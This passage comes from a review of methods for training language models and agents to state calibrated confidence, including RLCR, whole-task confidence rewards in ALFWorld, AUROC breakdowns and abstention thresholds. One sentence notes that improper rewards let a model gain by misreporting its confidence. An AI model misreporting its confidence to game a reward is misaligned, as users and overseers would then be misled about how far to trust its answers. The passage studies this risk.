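The model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate as the one trained with the correctness reward (62.1% against 63.0%). Unlike recalibration, RLCR also improved discrimination. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly because average confidence moved closer to accuracy, since stating 62% every time would have scored 0.24. On the six other tests, the ECE was still 0.21, although the AUROC stayed about as high. A hospital that trained a model this way should therefore still recalibrate it on local patients.

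Changing the reward improved calibration more than changing the prompt did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

These results may be hard to reproduce. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several lightly tuned attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. In the longest, average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. Training can also reduce accuracy, as it did when Xuan and colleagues trained a search agent with a reward based on the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two recent rewards are not proper, so a model trained with them may gain by misreporting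 its confidence.

### Rewarding confidence for the result of the whole task

RLCR scores confidence in a single answer, but an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Hathidara therefore trained agents so that the confidence they state at each step predicts the final result. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

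In each of 120 training rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Every confidence c that it stated during an attempt earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training made outputs more likely if they scored above the average for the six attempts at that task. Hathidara tested four variants of this reward, which adjusted the spread of the confidence levels or the weight of successes and failures, and a control with no calibration reward.

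On 128 new tasks, the trained agents' expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the control stayed at 0.43. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. About 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the trained agents' average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Their Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, about what they would have scored by always forecasting the base rate.

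Four versions of the AUROC are more revealing. A step can deserve high confidence because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the attempt has reached a stage where success is more likely, so the step number alone can predict success. Hathidara's comparisons remove these explanations one at a time. The first three rows of the table use only the first three steps of each attempt, where the step number doesn't help predict success, and the last row uses all steps.

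| Comparison | What gets compared | Untrained | Trained, four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Between tasks | The agent's average confidence in different tasks | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task, at equal depth | The same, at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

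The pooled score clearly improved for all four variants. The between-task score also rose for all four, but only one gain was statistically significant. Neither within-task comparison showed a significant gain. The agent had learned more about which tasks it would fail than about which attempts at the same task would fail.

The trained agent also recognised hard tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step every time. Training raised the pooled AUROC at that step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, before the agent had seen the result of any action. First-step confidence was still no better than chance at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. This may be because, when all six attempts at a task fail, the training reward pushes confidence down on all of them and gives the agent no better attempt to compare them with.

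The experiment measured within-task changes on only 7 to 13 tasks per variant, so it could have missed a modest gain. In a second text game, TextWorld, the within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose significantly, but only to 0.51, and the control reached 0.52. The pooled score improved slightly for a model twice the size, but that could be chance. In a live shopping test, the agents succeeded less than 2% of the time, too rarely to judge. A frontier model working on hospital records might not show the same pattern.

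### A hard category or a wrong judgment?

For example, suppose a triage agent judges 100 patients with ankle injuries and gets 95 right, then judges 100 with chest pain and gets 60 right. It states 95% confidence in every ankle judgment and 60% in every chest pain judgment. Its ECE is zero and its pooled AUROC is 0.75, which looks like a useful ability to spot its own mistakes.

Among the chest pain patients, however, the AUROC is 0.5. The agent has learned that chest pain cases are hard to judge, which triage nurses already know, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its 40 wrong judgments about these patients from its 60 right ones. A nurse with time to recheck 50 patients would do best to choose them all from the chest pain group, but would have to choose at random and would find about 20 of the 45 mistakes.

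An evaluator should therefore also calculate the AUROC separately for each main complaint, comparing forecasts made at the same stage of the visit. If the AUROC is high overall but near 0.5 within each complaint, a table of past error rates by complaint could replace the agent's confidence. The same check works in trading, where an agent may assign low confidence to bets on small biotechnology shares, which are unpredictable, without assigning lower confidence to the bad bets among them.

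### What each method offers a deployer

For a hospital that rents a commercial model, recalibration is usually the only option. It makes the threshold in a rule such as "refer if the risk exceeds 5%" correspond to an actual 5% risk, as long as someone keeps checking it against new outcomes. Shen adds a safeguard that uses 200 labelled cases to calculate an upper limit on the error rate among cases above a given confidence threshold. If no threshold meets the target error rate with 95% confidence, the system passes every case to a person. Only three of 22 combinations of model and test qualified with a target of 20%, and none did with a target of 10%. One model's true error rate was about 8%, but 200 cases were too few to show with 95% confidence that it was below 10%.

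A firm that runs its own open model can also improve the model's discrimination by training it with RLCR. The firm can run the agent several times and weight each answer by the agent's stated confidence. Damani and colleagues found this more accurate than a simple majority vote.

Training on the result of the whole task suits agents that work in many steps. After this training, the success rate among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A supervisor could use this confidence to decide which runs to leave alone. But using it to choose the more promising half of the tasks worked no better than before training.

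### Reporting uncertainty without acting on it

After training, Hathidara's agents predicted their failures more accurately but still succeeded in only 19% to 20% of attempts, compared with 20% before. They had no option to stop or ask for help, and RLCR models must also always answer. Models don't learn when to decline from either reward, so a model could learn to report its uncertainty well and go on acting as before. Wang and colleagues found models that stated doubts but kept answering even as the penalty for mistakes rose.

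Suppose instead that ordinary code applies the threshold, giving the model's answer only when its confidence is at least t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and declining scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is half the RLCR reward. Training with RLCR therefore prepares a model for a threshold that its developers don't yet know.

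The alternative is to train the model's decision about whether to answer. The prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer or the confidence required to answer, and training rewards the model for answering or declining accordingly. Mohamadi and colleagues' small models learned to abstain this way, and Aggarwal's learned to decline unknowable questions.

Some models already act in line with the confidence they state. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Neither this result nor Barkan and colleagues' result on programming contracts conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who tested whether models decline more often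 as the consequences of mistakes get worse.

The effect of calibration training is also hard to predict, because a model's stated confidence may partly express its readiness to commit. Training stated confidence to match results might make the model commit more wisely, or it might change the number without changing that readiness. Running the same test before and after RLCR would show which happens.
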